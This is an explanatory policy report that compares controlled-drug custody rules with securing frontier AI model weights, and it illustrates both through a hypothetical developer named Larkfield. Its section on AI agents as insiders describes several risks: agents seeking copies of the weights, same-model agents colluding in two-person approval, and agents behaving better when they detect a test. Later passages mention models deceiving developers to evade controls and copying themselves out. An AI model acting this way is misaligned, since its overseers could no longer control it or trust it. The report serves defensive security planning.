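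The hospital's experience suggests that if Larkfield required a second signature for all 524 start-ups, the approvers would soon sign without reading. Larkfield therefore requires one only for rare and dangerous actions, such as making a copy, changing the monitoring software or raising somebody's quota, which happen perhaps ten times a month in total.

Larkfield also stops people from choosing who approves their requests. A dishonest engineer in a group of 12 who can pick his approver needs only one accomplice among his 11 colleagues. If the system picks at random, the accomplice will get the request only one time in 11, and otherwise an honest colleague will see it. The engineer could keep submitting and withdrawing requests until the system picked his accomplice, so Larkfield treats a withdrawn request as a warning sign.

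The security team occasionally submits a request that should be rejected, to check whether approvers read what they sign. An approver who approves half of all requests without reading them would have about a 3% chance of passing five such tests. RAND lists occasional integrity testing of employees at SL4. Larkfield tells its staff that the tests exist but not when they will happen, because secret testing would damage the trust that makes people report concerns.

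### Decoy files

A decoy is a fake copy of the weights that no honest employee has a reason to open. RAND suggests leaving one on a poorly secured server, with an alert if anyone reads it, but notes that many experts think decoys are ineffective.

NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes a decoy model file that can alert its owner after it is stolen. Some common model file formats can contain code that runs when someone loads the file. NVIDIA's engineers added code that looks up a unique internet address, which triggers the alert. A thief could avoid the alert by loading the file on a disconnected machine, or by checking the file first and removing the code. NVIDIA prefers safer formats that do not allow embedded code, so the decoy would look old-fashioned beside modern weights.

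Decoys are best at catching intruders who are still searching the network. They are less useful against the 31 people on Larkfield's list, who know where the real file is and would never need to open a fake. But a decoy takes almost no effort or money to set up, and because honest staff have no reason to touch it, an alert deserves immediate attention. Larkfield puts two on its research network and tells only three members of the security team about them.

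Developers disclose little about how they monitor their own staff, and Anthropic does not claim that its controls would stop sophisticated insiders. Most of the measures above are therefore better documented as recommendations than as things developers do, and there is no public record of how often they have caught anyone.

### AI agents as insiders

Developers now let AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) write code and run experiments on internal systems. An agent with an engineer's access can do what the engineer can, so the insider programme should cover it. In 2026, AI agents entered OpenAI's systems, and the company later conceded it should have acted on earlier warnings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

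Some controls designed for people work poorly on AI agents. An agent has no debts or criminal record to check, and the threat of prosecution does not deter it. It works through the night, so an alert for activity at odd hours would go off constantly. It can also make thousands of requests in the time an engineer takes to make one, so a limit that depends on a person noticing would take effect too late.

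Two-person approval may fail when both parties are AI agents running on the same model, because the flaw that leads one to request a copy of the weights may also lead the other to approve it. Two such agents are less independent than two nurses who are friends. Comparing agents with their peers has the same weakness, because if they all misbehave in the same way, none will stand out.

In other ways, agents are easier to supervise. Larkfield can log every command an agent gives, restrict it to one task, and withdraw its access at once without a disciplinary hearing. It can also test the agent with thousands of simulated opportunities for misuse before giving it real access, though an agent that can tell a test from real work may behave better in the test.

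Larkfield gives each agent its own identity and a named person who is responsible for it, so the logs never show an agent's actions under an engineer's name. Agents share their owner's monthly quota, because otherwise a researcher with 50 agents could take out 50 GB a month instead of 1 GB.

| Action | People allowed | Agents allowed | Check before it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a machine that loads the weights | 26 at the three monitored sites | Yes, for scheduled tasks | Match with the work schedule |
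| Experiment on the weights | 12 researchers | Yes, within the owner's quota | 1 GB a month leaves the server |
| Make a stored copy | 4 | No | A randomly chosen colleague and the head of security |
| Change the monitoring software | 3 in the security team | They may propose changes | Two people read and approve the change |

The ban on agents making copies is a small burden because Larkfield makes few copies. The last rule takes more work because agents write most of the company's code, and people have to read each proposed change to the monitoring software closely enough to understand it. An approver who signs a long change because the tests passed is like the nurse who enters her code without looking.

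### Sharing warnings between custodians

A thief with access to the management software at all three of Larkfield's monitored sites could take a third of the file from each, as a pill mill spreads its orders across suppliers. Each site would then have 333 GB of unexplained traffic instead of a full terabyte, or only about 21 GB with the smaller file. Larkfield therefore adds up the unexplained traffic at the three sites, as the clearinghouse adds up a pharmacy's orders.

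Customers who attempt distillation can split their questions in the same way. RAND recommends adding up unusual queries across each user's sessions, and across all users at a given time, to expose groups of fake accounts. This works only if the cloud region and data centre 2 pool their records. The sites don't need to share what customers wrote, because the totals and account details are enough for a first check.

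Warnings about people are harder to share. If the cloud provider removes an engineer for reading memory he had no reason to read, Larkfield and any other developer whose weights he could reach need to know the same day. But the provider may fear a lawsuit from the engineer or embarrassment in front of its customers. The drug settlement partly addresses this with a fixed deadline, a standard report form and protection for decisions made in good faith. Larkfield writes similar terms into its contract, with a deadline of one day instead of five because a copy of the weights can leave much faster than a truckload of tablets.

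A contract between a developer and its hosting provider covers only those two companies, but the provider also hosts rival developers, and an intruder who fails at one may try the next. A clearinghouse for companies that hold model weights could warn the others without naming the company that reported the attempt, just as the drug clearinghouse conceals which distributor made each sale. It would need far fewer members, but they compete fiercely, and a record of all their security failures would be worth stealing.

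The government customer agrees to receive warnings but not to send any about its own staff, since those may be secret. If one of the customer's five named people came under suspicion, Larkfield might find out only when that person's name was missing from the next list.

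## Reporting losses, inspecting custodians and penalising failure

The warnings that Larkfield exchanges with its custodians stay between companies. A pharmacy that finds tablets missing must also tell the government, which can then inspect, suspend or fine it.

### One business day

The eCFR's *Other security controls for practitioners* requires pharmacies, hospitals and doctors to notify the local DEA office in writing within one business day of discovering a theft or significant loss of controlled drugs. They must also file a detailed account on Form 106 within 45 days of the discovery. Manufacturers and distributors have a similar rule. A pharmacist who notices on Friday afternoon that 60 oxycodone tablets are missing has until Monday to send a short note and about six weeks to find out what happened.

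The Drug Enforcement Administration's (DEA) *Reporting Theft or Significant Loss of Controlled Substances* (2023) gives registrants 45 days to file the theft or loss form. The agency had proposed 15 days, but most commenters objected that a proper investigation takes longer. Some also asked it to drop the one-day notice as redundant, but DEA kept the notice so that it can act at once. Registrants filed 37,047 of these forms in 2018, or about 100 a day.

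The rule lists factors for judging whether a loss is "significant", such as the quantity relative to the size of the business, whether particular people had access, and whether the losses form a pattern. The Drug Enforcement Administration refused to define the term because the same loss can be trivial for one registrant and alarming for another. A factory may regularly lose a little powder to humidity, while a few tablets a week from one pharmacy shelf may add up to a reportable loss. That is reasonable, but it leaves the decision to the company, and reporting a loss would embarrass it.

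DEA has not defined "discovery" either, though it accepts that people discover a loss in stages. Larkfield would also have trouble deciding when it had discovered a loss. Its first monthly count showed a decryption key that nobody could account for, which might have been the first sign of a theft or only a software fault. If discovery means certainty, the time limit for reporting might not start until the file is on a message board. A short early notice followed by a full report suits this situation, because the notice only has to state that something is wrong.

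### A theft that has hurt nobody

DEA's rule applies whether or not anyone has swallowed the missing tablets. The American laws on frontier AI are narrower.

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers the exfiltration of a frontier model's weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". When strangers downloaded Larkfield's model from the message board, none of them had yet hurt anybody with it, so the law didn't require the company to report the leak. The separate 24-hour deadline for imminent danger didn't apply either, because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents.

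New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline. Developers have 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred, or learn enough to reasonably believe so, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same condition about death or injury as California's law.

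New York legislators originally passed a broader version. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a bill that covered theft or accidental release of the weights if the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Larkfield's leak would probably have met that test. The governor signed the final text in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that it brought key definitions into line with California's, so New York's short reporting deadline applies to a much rarer event.

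Both laws have stricter reporting rules for a model that evades its controls than for a person who steals it. A company must report when its model deceives it to get around the company's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The duty applies even if nobody is injured. If a model tricked Larkfield's monitors and copied itself out, the company might have to report it, but an engineer who carried out the same file on a drive would not trigger the duty.

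The EU's rule is broader but less clear. Companies that sign its Code of Practice agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* counts exfiltration of weights as such a breach. Its definition of exfiltration does not mention harm and covers access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by an unauthorised actor or the model itself.

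A reluctant company could still argue that it need not report a theft. The Code's deadlines apply to "serious incidents", which the EU's AI Act defines as events that lead to harms such as death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code also gives the Act's definitions priority over its own wording. But the Code is meant to be interpreted in light of its purpose. Its reference to stolen weights would have very little effect if it covered only thefts that had already caused such harm, so a cautious company would report the theft.

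Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a 72-hour deadline in Illinois's new law. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the law generally tracks those of California and New York, so it probably has the same gap.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Must a developer report stolen weights if nobody is hurt? |
|---|---|---|
| DEA (drugs) | One business day | Not applicable, but missing tablets are enough |
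| EU Code of Practice | Five days | Probably |
| California | 15 days | No |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, from 2027 | 72 hours | Probably not |

The drug rule is the better model because a government can do the most with a report in the days after a theft, when it can warn other developers that use the same cloud provider or look for the thief before he passes the weights on. By the time somebody is injured, the thief may have had the weights for a year, and the developer may never learn that the stolen copy was involved. A broader duty to report "unauthorised access" could cover every engineer who opened the wrong folder, but legislators could limit it to weights that have left secure storage. Even under a broad definition, a few dozen developers would not file 37,000 reports a year.

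The state laws also put the duty to report on developers alone. Every DEA registrant must report its own losses, so a wholesaler cannot leave reporting to the manufacturer. If an engineer at Larkfield's cloud provider stole the weights, the state laws would not require the provider to report it, and Larkfield would depend on the one-day warning clause in its contract.

### What a DEA inspector checks

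DEA investigators can arrive without an appointment. They show their credentials and a written notice of inspection, and if the owner refuses entry, they need a warrant. At a pharmacy, they typically choose a few drugs that thieves favour, then check the stock against the records and the recorded deliveries against the supplier's figures.

DEA inspectors check the safe, the alarm, the order forms and past loss reports, and ask who has access to the drugs. Federal regulations (eCFR) bar registrants from giving access to anyone who has been convicted of a drug felony or whose own DEA registration has been revoked. At a distributor, inspectors also examine how the company identifies suspicious orders.

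How often this happens depends on the type of business. DOJ OIG describes the schedule in force in 2017:

- Manufacturers, distributors, importers, exporters and addiction treatment programmes received a full inspection at least every three years.
- Doctors with special permission to treat opioid addiction from their offices received one every five years. Congress has since abolished that permission.
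- New registrants of these kinds received a visit within a year, as did those that DEA had recently disciplined.
- Pharmacies, hospitals and other doctors had no fixed cycle, so a visit normally followed a tip, a complaint or a discrepancy.

The schedule focused on the businesses that handle the most drugs but left out nearly all of the 1.7 million registrants, including the pharmacies that had the most thefts.

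### The work plan

DEA headquarters turned this cycle into an annual work plan for each field division and judged the divisions on whether they completed it. DOJ OIG found that this left investigators little time for registrants they suspected. One investigator told OIG staff he was frustrated at inspecting the same businesses over and over.

From 2013 to 2016, one DEA field division pursued pharmacies that dispensed unusually large numbers of pills. The operation led 134 registrants to surrender their registrations, and DEA issued 24 orders to show cause, which begin the process of revoking a registration. The operation was not part of the work plan, and the programme manager felt that her superiors did not appreciate it and just wanted the plan completed. Robert Patterson, then DEA's acting head, conceded that the plans were too rigid, and DEA loosened them for fiscal 2019.

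The agency also struggled to show that its inspections worked. GAO's *Prescription Drug Control* (2011) found that DEA's performance measures did not clearly show any effect on diversion. In response, DEA added measures such as the number of public education events it held, and GAO closed its recommendation as implemented.

Fixed inspection cycles are still useful because without them an agency may never visit a business that nobody complains about. Auditors of model weights could keep a minimum cycle and reserve, say, half their hours for sites with warning signs. This is easy to do with Larkfield's four sites.

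### Arriving without notice

A custodian that knows the date of a visit can tidy up beforehand. Suppose the cloud provider's staff leave an unapproved machine connected to the model's servers for a total of 60 days a year. If Larkfield announces its annual visit a week ahead, they will disconnect the machine and the inspector will find nothing. A single visit on a random day has a 16% chance of finding it, and four such visits have about a 51% chance:

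1 − (1 − 60/365)⁴ ≈ 0.51

Larkfield could run the same checks remotely every day, and for most faults it should. But a remote check can't show a probe attached to a chip, an unlabelled network cable, or a backup drive in somebody's desk, so an inspector has to look in person. The inspector also has to vary the dates of the visits. At the veterans' hospitals, visits bunched at the end of the month, so nurses could have guessed when one was due.

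The cloud provider agrees to four unannounced visits a year. It insists on escorting the inspector because the building also holds other customers' machines. The contract therefore limits the inspector's wait at the front desk to 30 minutes.

### The power to suspend

DOJ OIG counted 59 immediate suspension orders, which stop a registrant's trade at once, in fiscal 2011 and 45 in 2012, but only 14 in 2013 and 6 in 2017. DEA's former head of diversion control pointed out that two large operations against Florida pill mills had inflated the earlier figures.

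Florida explains only part of the fall. It accounted for 65 of the 142 orders issued from 2010 to 2012, and for one of the 43 issued in the next five years. Outside Florida, DEA orders fell by two-thirds, from about 26 a year to about 8.

A court case probably contributed to the fall in suspension orders. In February 2012 a federal judge blocked an order against Cardinal Health because DEA had not shown him how the company posed an imminent threat. DEA returned later that month with more of its evidence and won, but a senior DEA lawyer said the judge complained that the agency was "cutting corners". A manager involved in the case said that DEA's use of the orders slowed afterwards. Congress raised the standard of proof in April 2016, but by then the number of orders had already collapsed.

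DEA's investigators and lawyers also worked badly together, and Patterson called the relationship historically "toxic". In March 2015 investigators asked for a suspension order against a California doctor. They had evidence that the doctor was giving opioids to three addicted patients in exchange for sex. The lawyers replied that the file contained none of the prescriptions in question. The lawyers' objection was reasonable, but DEA took until September 2016 to issue even an ordinary order to show cause against the doctor, who later went to prison.

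The ordinary route was also slow after a judge had recommended a decision. Between 2010 and 2017, DEA's head took an average of 302 days to make the decision final, and the registrant could usually keep trading in the meantime.

Larkfield can suspend a custodian without a judge by refusing to release decryption keys. The cloud provider's machines would then be unable to load the model the next time they started, but those already running would continue until someone shut them down. The contract therefore also requires the provider to stop them within an hour of a request.

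The power to suspend a site is easy to abuse or neglect. The cloud region produces 30% of Larkfield's responses, so a manager with a sales target will be inclined to wait for more evidence. Larkfield's head of security can therefore suspend any site for up to 72 hours without anyone else's approval. The board must approve a longer suspension, based on written evidence. An unnecessary suspension means a few days of slower service, which does much less harm than hesitating during a real theft.

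### What companies paid, and when

The largest penalties came long after the conduct they punished. In January 2017 the Justice Department announced that McKesson, one of the three biggest US drug distributors, would pay $150 million for failing to report suspicious orders. In Colorado it had processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 as suspicious. McKesson had already paid $13.25 million in 2008 over similar failures. The 2017 penalty came four to nine years after the Colorado orders and was less than 0.1% of a year's revenue. DEA also suspended the registrations of several McKesson warehouses, which may have mattered more to the company.

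In April 2025 Walgreens, a pharmacy chain, agreed to pay up to $350 million to settle allegations that it had filled millions of invalid prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs between August 2012 and March 2023. The government alleged that managers pressed pharmacists to work fast and ignored evidence that stores were filling unlawful prescriptions. Walgreens admitted no liability. It had settled an earlier case for $80 million in 2013, and most of the alleged conduct came after that settlement.

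The 2022 settlement that created the distributors' clearinghouse cost far more, up to $21 billion over 18 years, because most states and thousands of local governments had sued. By then, the shipments in the Washington Post's data were 10 to 16 years old.

Hospitals pay less, often for poor record-keeping rather than the theft itself. Debevoise's *Controlled Substance Enforcement* (2026) lists a health system that agreed in March 2026 to pay $3.2 million over hundreds of alleged violations, including failure to report thefts or losses to the DEA. In July 2025 a hospital network agreed to pay $2.75 million after a pharmacy technician stole drugs using a colleague's login. In 2022 another hospital paid $1.9 million after a technician took nearly 18,000 doses, or about $106 a dose.

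A ten-year delay would matter even more for weights, because a frontier model may be obsolete within two or three years, and the managers who skimped on its security may have moved to other companies long before a fine arrives. Prompt penalties in custodians' contracts are likely to have more effect.

### Making it cheaper to report

A penalty for losing the weights can also encourage a custodian to hide the loss. A provider that cares only about money will report a theft if

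cost of reporting < chance that someone finds out × cost of having hidden it

Suppose Larkfield's contract charges the cloud provider $10 million for a theft it reports and $20 million for one it conceals. If the provider puts the chance of discovery at 30%, concealment costs it $6 million on average, so it has a financial reason to conceal the theft. If Larkfield cuts the charge to $2 million for thefts reported within a day, reporting becomes cheaper. These figures are invented, but real providers could face the same incentive, because a theft by an intelligence service may never be discovered.

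The state fines look weak by this measure. The New York State Senate's text allows fines on large developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If Larkfield expects to lose $10 million in sales by admitting a breach, a $1 million fine will not persuade it to report, even if discovery is certain. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Larkfield, with an invented revenue of $600 million, the maximum would be about $18 million.

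Legislators have done more to reduce the risks of reporting. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries. Under the EU's Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. California also makes discovery more likely by protecting whistleblowers, and Wilson Sonsini notes that covered employees can sue if the company retaliates.

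### Audits of developers

Illinois will be the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The developer must publish a high-level summary of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it and give the state a full copy on request. According to Skadden, the auditor needs expertise in the safety of frontier models. Wilson Sonsini reports that the developer must give the auditor any materials the audit reasonably requires, including unredacted ones.

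The law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Skadden refers to compliance with the Act's obligations in general, while DLA Piper (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* limit the audit to the section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists cybersecurity among the subjects a framework must cover, so the audit covers the security of weights on either reading.

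A DEA investigator measures a pharmacy against rules that the government wrote, but an Illinois auditor will largely measure a developer against a framework that the developer wrote. Larkfield could pass with 500 people on its access list if its framework promised only to "restrict access to weights", but one forgotten account could make it fail if the framework promised a limit of 31. Vague frameworks are easier to pass, so developers have a reason to promise less. State officials could counter this by reading the frameworks and objecting to those that promise too little, or by adopting a common standard such as RAND's security levels.

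The law also gives the auditor a right to materials, but it is unclear whether that includes trying to break in. An auditor who reads only policies and logs could miss problems, as the veterans' hospital inspectors did when they counted boxes without opening them.

Some federal proposals would go beyond yearly visits. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for evaluators inside labs. Neither plan was law in early December 2026.

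The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. An evaluator who works in the building would see the shortcuts that staff hide from a visitor, but might also grow friendly with the staff. To limit that risk, the Commission moves its inspectors on after at most seven years. An evaluator with access to the weights would also be one more insider who could leak them. Larkfield could give evaluators its logs, registers and test results without giving them access to the weights.

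### Testing the controls

Larkfield hires an auditor after the leak instead of waiting until 2028. It asks the auditor to test the controls themselves, which can be done without giving the auditor a usable copy of the weights.

The simulated theft is the most informative. The auditor creates a 63 GB file of random numbers, about the size of Larkfield's weights after 16-fold compression, and places it where an intruder could have left a stolen copy. A tester with an ordinary engineer's account then tries to move it out. If the alarms fail, only random numbers escape. Larkfield tells only the chief executive and the head of security about the test, so it also shows how the staff respond.

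To test the watermark, the auditor takes the marked layer of the weights from a running machine and gives it, on a server with no outside connection, to the team that holds the secret list. The team has to name the machine. The three monitored sites have 200 machines in total, so a lucky guess is very unlikely.

The results are invented:

| Test | What the auditor does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copy register | Searches disks at the three monitored sites without seeing the register | One extra copy, of an old version, on a retired machine at the cloud region |
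| Named people | Compares the list with payroll and door records | One engineer at the cloud provider had left 19 days earlier |
| Outbound data | Recalculates ten random days, then tries to send 15 GB from data centre 1 | Totals match; the limit stops the transfer at 10 GB |
| Simulated theft | Makes ten attempts by different routes | Staff stop seven |
| Watermark | Takes the marked layer from four machines, then an average over 20 machines at data centre 2 | Right machine four times; only the site for the average |
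| Loss report | Tells the provider on a Friday evening that a backup drive is missing | Larkfield hears 31 hours later; the contract allows 24 |
| Government machine room | Reads the customer's monthly letters | Not audited |

The old copy is harmless because Larkfield destroyed its key months ago. The departed engineer's account is more serious, since someone could have used it without anybody noticing. Larkfield had asked the provider to report departures within a day, but had never checked whether it did.

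All three successful thefts went through software that sends backups to an outside storage company. Larkfield's daily account listed this traffic as approved, so nobody looked at its size or contents. Larkfield now holds any backup that is more than 10% larger than usual and asks the auditor to repeat the test a month later.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a failure rate. Three of the ten thefts succeeded, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 7% to 65%. Even if staff had stopped all ten, Larkfield could still have been missing about one theft in four. It decides to run two simulated thefts a month, which will give it a much better estimate within a year.

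If the Illinois rules already applied, Larkfield would have 30 days to publish a summary. A precise account of the backup route would help the next thief, so Larkfield would do better to fix the fault first and then publish the number of successful thefts without describing the method.

The last row counts against Larkfield, even though nothing went wrong there, because nobody has tested the customer's controls. The customer refuses to admit the auditor, but agrees to have its own inspectors run the simulated theft twice a year and tell Larkfield how many attempts succeeded.

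## What strict custody costs, and the case against it

Larkfield's controls have already lost it one customer, the software company that wanted its own copy of the weights. Drug controls have done considerably more harm to lawful users. Some critics think that trying to secure model weights is misguided.

### Shortages of medicine

GAO's *Drug Shortages* (2015) counted 168 US shortages of medicines containing controlled substances between January 2001 and June 2013, lasting nearly a year on average. Some parents phoned more than 30 pharmacies to find their children's attention deficit medication. Hospitals postponed operations for lack of anaesthetics, and during a morphine shortage some patients died after staff miscalculated the dose of a painkiller. GAO also cites an estimate that US hospitals spend about $216 million a year on labour to manage shortages of all drugs, controlled or not.

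The quotas are partly to blame. Every year from 2001 to 2014, DEA missed its deadlines for setting them. In 2011 and 2012 it gave manufacturers their quotas about six months late, generally in late December for production due to start in January. Companies that asked for more during the year waited an average of 58 days for an answer. DEA said it had too few staff.

The size of that part is harder to determine. Manufacturers told FDA that quota problems had caused 7 of 40 shortages of Schedule II drugs between January 2010 and June 2013, and attributed the other 33 to causes such as production delays and poor quality. They may prefer to blame a regulator rather than their own factories, so 7 could be too high. But many of the same companies said that late quotas had also made shortages worse. DEA objected that GAO itself could not establish a causal link.

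DEA reported in 2016 that it was meeting its deadlines, and GAO closed all its recommendations. But the 2026 quotas came out 35 days after the legal deadline (Anson, 2026, *DEA Cuts Oxycodone Supply, But Raises Production of Morphine in Surprise Move*).

In *Bound by Quota*, Wosińska and Graham (2026) describe a problem that would remain even if DEA issued its quotas on time. Suppose patients need 120 units of a drug and the quota allows 100. Sales will then be 100, and because DEA relies heavily on past sales to forecast demand, next year's quota will start from 100 too. The same reliance on sales let the oxycodone quota rise as pill mill sales grew.

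A factory breakdown makes this worse, because DEA believes it cannot give the factory's unused quota to a competitor unless the owner surrenders it. The owner has a reason to keep it, since past production influences future shares. DEA issued 383 national quotas from 2021 to 2025 and changed only 20 during the year, lowering 6 of those. In February 2026, FDA still listed morphine, fentanyl, hydromorphone and the main stimulants as in shortage.

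In May 2026, DEA proposed collecting more data on production cycles to prevent drug shortages. *Comments on DEA's proposed rule on manufacturing and procurement quotas* (Wosińska and Graham, 2026) argues that the proposal misdiagnoses the problem. *Fixing the controlled substance quota system* (Wosińska) proposes moving quota-setting entirely to FDA.

Larkfield's cap on copies could fail in the same way. If the company reviewed the cap only by counting existing copies, it would always find that the cap was high enough, so it also keeps a list of the requests it refused.

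### Refusing the wrong people

Suppliers who fear DEA can be stricter than DEA requires. GAO's *Prescription Drugs* (2015) estimated from a survey of DEA registrants that 57% of distributors had tightened their limits on pharmacies' orders. Of those, 84% said DEA's enforcement had influenced them to a great or moderate extent. Among pharmacies that had faced stricter limits, 52 of 84 individual pharmacies and 18 of 29 chains said the limits had seriously or moderately hampered their ability to supply patients with a real need.

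One distributor told GAO that it refused to send large volumes to pharmacies and doctors specialising in pain, even when it had no evidence of diversion. A pharmacy turned new patients away without checking their prescriptions because it feared its distributor would cut it off. DEA officials said they had rarely heard of such problems, and that a pharmacy without stock should help the patient find another. GAO pointed out that this is little help to someone who has cancer or lives in a rural area with few pharmacies. The survey is limited because GAO asked businesses that have their own reasons to dislike the rules, and could not count the patients who went without medicine.

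Complaints continued after the 2022 settlement with the three big distributors. Carrier Management (2022) carried a Reuters report on pharmacists who could no longer dispense stimulants together with sedatives, a combination that psychiatrists routinely prescribe. Wholesalers had told five of them, each in a different state, that they would lose their supply of every controlled drug. Fortune (2023) describes legitimate prescriptions that went unfilled because a pharmacy had reached a limit it was not allowed to know. Becker's Hospital Review's *$21B opioid settlement is ‘disrupting patient care,’ APhA CEO says* reports tens of thousands of cancelled orders.

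No federal rule sets these limits, according to DEA guidance in papers that the California State Board of Pharmacy considered in 2025. Distributors are cautious because they can lose billions by supplying a pill mill but only a sale by refusing a genuine patient.

The cost of keeping the records is harder to estimate because more than two million registrants each bear a little of it. Manufacturers bear some of it when they apply for quotas. Wosińska and Graham count about 4,000 quota decisions a year for individual factories, each starting with an application that lists sales, stocks and production plans. The duties also keep growing. DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026) gives pharmacies until January 2028 to begin reporting certain prescription data, and prescribers until January 2032. The five-year wait for prescribers suggests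 that DEA expects the work to be considerable.

### Whether tighter supply drove people to heroin

The most serious criticism of the controls is that people who could no longer get pills turned to heroin and illicit fentanyl, which are more dangerous. Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested this in West Virginia in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, using DEA sales data and 9,419 opioid deaths from 2005 to 2020. They looked for the event that best marked when heroin and fentanyl began to account for a growing share of the deaths.

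The two candidate dates were August 2010, when a version of OxyContin that was harder to snort or inject replaced the old one, and the third quarter of 2011, when shipments of oxycodone and hydrocodone tablets to the state peaked. The second date fitted the data on deaths better, which suggests that the shrinking supply mattered more than the new tablet.

That result is fragile. When the researchers counted the drugs by strength instead of by tablet, shipments peaked at the end of 2012, and that date fitted no better than the date the tablet changed. The two main candidates are also only a year apart, in one state.

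Other research is also mixed. *Opioids and Chronic Pain*, a review, cites a finding that heroin deaths rose most in the states where people had misused OxyContin most before the tablet changed. But *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* reports that only a small proportion of patients prescribed opioids seem to switch to heroin, and that some studies date the shift to before 2010, when most of the new restrictions had not begun. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* concludes that the limits probably helped to stabilise deaths from prescription opioids by 2011 and may have added to deaths from heroin. Tighter supply very likely pushed some already dependent people towards heroin, but the number is unknown.

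Users of AI have an easier substitute. The software company that Larkfield turned down can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and install it in its customers' hospitals. Anyone can strip the safeguards from such a model, so Larkfield's refusal protects its weights but may leave the hospitals with a less safe product.

### What custody costs a developer

Strict custody hurts a developer mainly by slowing its work. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written soon after GPT-4.5's release in early 2025, Miles Brundage points out that if fewer employees can reach the weights, fewer can contribute to research on them. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks most individual measures do little harm. But he considers a package untenable if it would slow a company by half or annoy its researchers into joining a competitor. Requiring government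 clearance for everyone would fail too, because American developers depend on many people who are not citizens.

The strictest security level in RAND's 2026 report on protecting know-how would involve a ban on remote work, restrictions on travel, and possibly on-site living quarters. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about such measures, though neither side denied that strong security was needed or that it would be a burden. RAND expects the burden to be lighter for weights, which can stay on a few servers.

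Outside safety testers lose access as well. Suppose a tester wants to study the internal workings of Larkfield's model, and each layer produces 16,000 numbers per token, stored at two bytes each. Under Larkfield's limit of 1 GB a month, the tester could take away data from one layer for about 31,000 tokens, or some 23,000 words. With 100 layers, the limit would cover only about 230 words. Larkfield can let the tester run the analysis on the company's server and take away only the results, but then the tester depends on the company's machines and goodwill to check its claims.

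Closing sites would be the most expensive step. The cloud region handles 30% of Larkfield's responses, so if revenue is proportional to traffic, it brings in about $180 million of the company's $600 million a year. Closing it would cut the expected loss from a leak by only about $19 million. Some of the traffic could move to data centre 2, but the lost revenue would probably still exceed that reduction.

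A developer that pays for strict custody competes with others that may not. Brundage notes that a hacked company might suffer no financial or reputational harm if the public never found out, so the market does not reliably reward careful firms. Drug companies have less of this problem because DEA rules apply to all their American competitors. Brundage proposes sharing the cost, with governments funding research into secure hardware and companies publishing designs that others can reuse.

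### The argument from Unix

Alec Muffett, in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, goes further and argues that guarding weights will matter less as models improve. He started working with large computers in 1985 and watched earlier attempts to control three things fail: the source code of the Unix operating system, cryptography, and copied music and films.

Muffett's main case is Unix. Universities needed the code for research, so AT&T licensed it to them under severe restrictions, which people largely ignored. Enthusiasts copied and hoarded it for about twenty years. Around 1995, the free system Linux became a credible replacement, and the secret lost most of its value. Muffett thinks RAND's advice would suit a personnel database but is useless for frontier models. He thinks the way to win is to publish widely and keep innovating faster than everyone else.

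The history is good evidence about secrets that owners have to share with their users. Universities had to read the Unix code to do their work, and every listener has to receive the song. Drug companies also have to hand over the product itself, but Larkfield does not. Cryptography is closer to the know-how that RAND's 2026 report covers, since anyone who understands a method can write it down again.

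Linux won because programmers wrote a substitute for Unix, not because somebody leaked it. That supports the claim that custody loses its value once others can build something as good, which is narrower than Muffett's claim. He makes the same point about AI when he notes that hobbyists were soon running a model with 671 billion weights on $1,500 computers. They had no need to steal it, because it was an open-weight model.

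Muffett judges by commercial success and says little about misuse. A company that publishes its weights may well succeed commercially and still give a dangerous tool to people who could not have built one.

Brundage accepts much of the pessimism. He notes that Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, reportedly cost around a billion dollars, and he doubts that companies can protect most of their algorithmic secrets. He would concentrate on protecting the weights because the file is huge and almost nobody needs direct access to it. As examples of successful protection, he cites nuclear weapons, which nobody has stolen and used on a city, and the master keys that secure websites rely on.

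His examples make his case look a little stronger than it is. A master key is tiny and rarely leaves its vault, whereas Larkfield loads its weights onto about 200 machines. Brundage conceded that the hardware for protecting weights in use was not yet ready for the largest models. But he aims only to make stealing a model more expensive than building one, which a developer can do without stopping every spy.

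### How long the lead lasts

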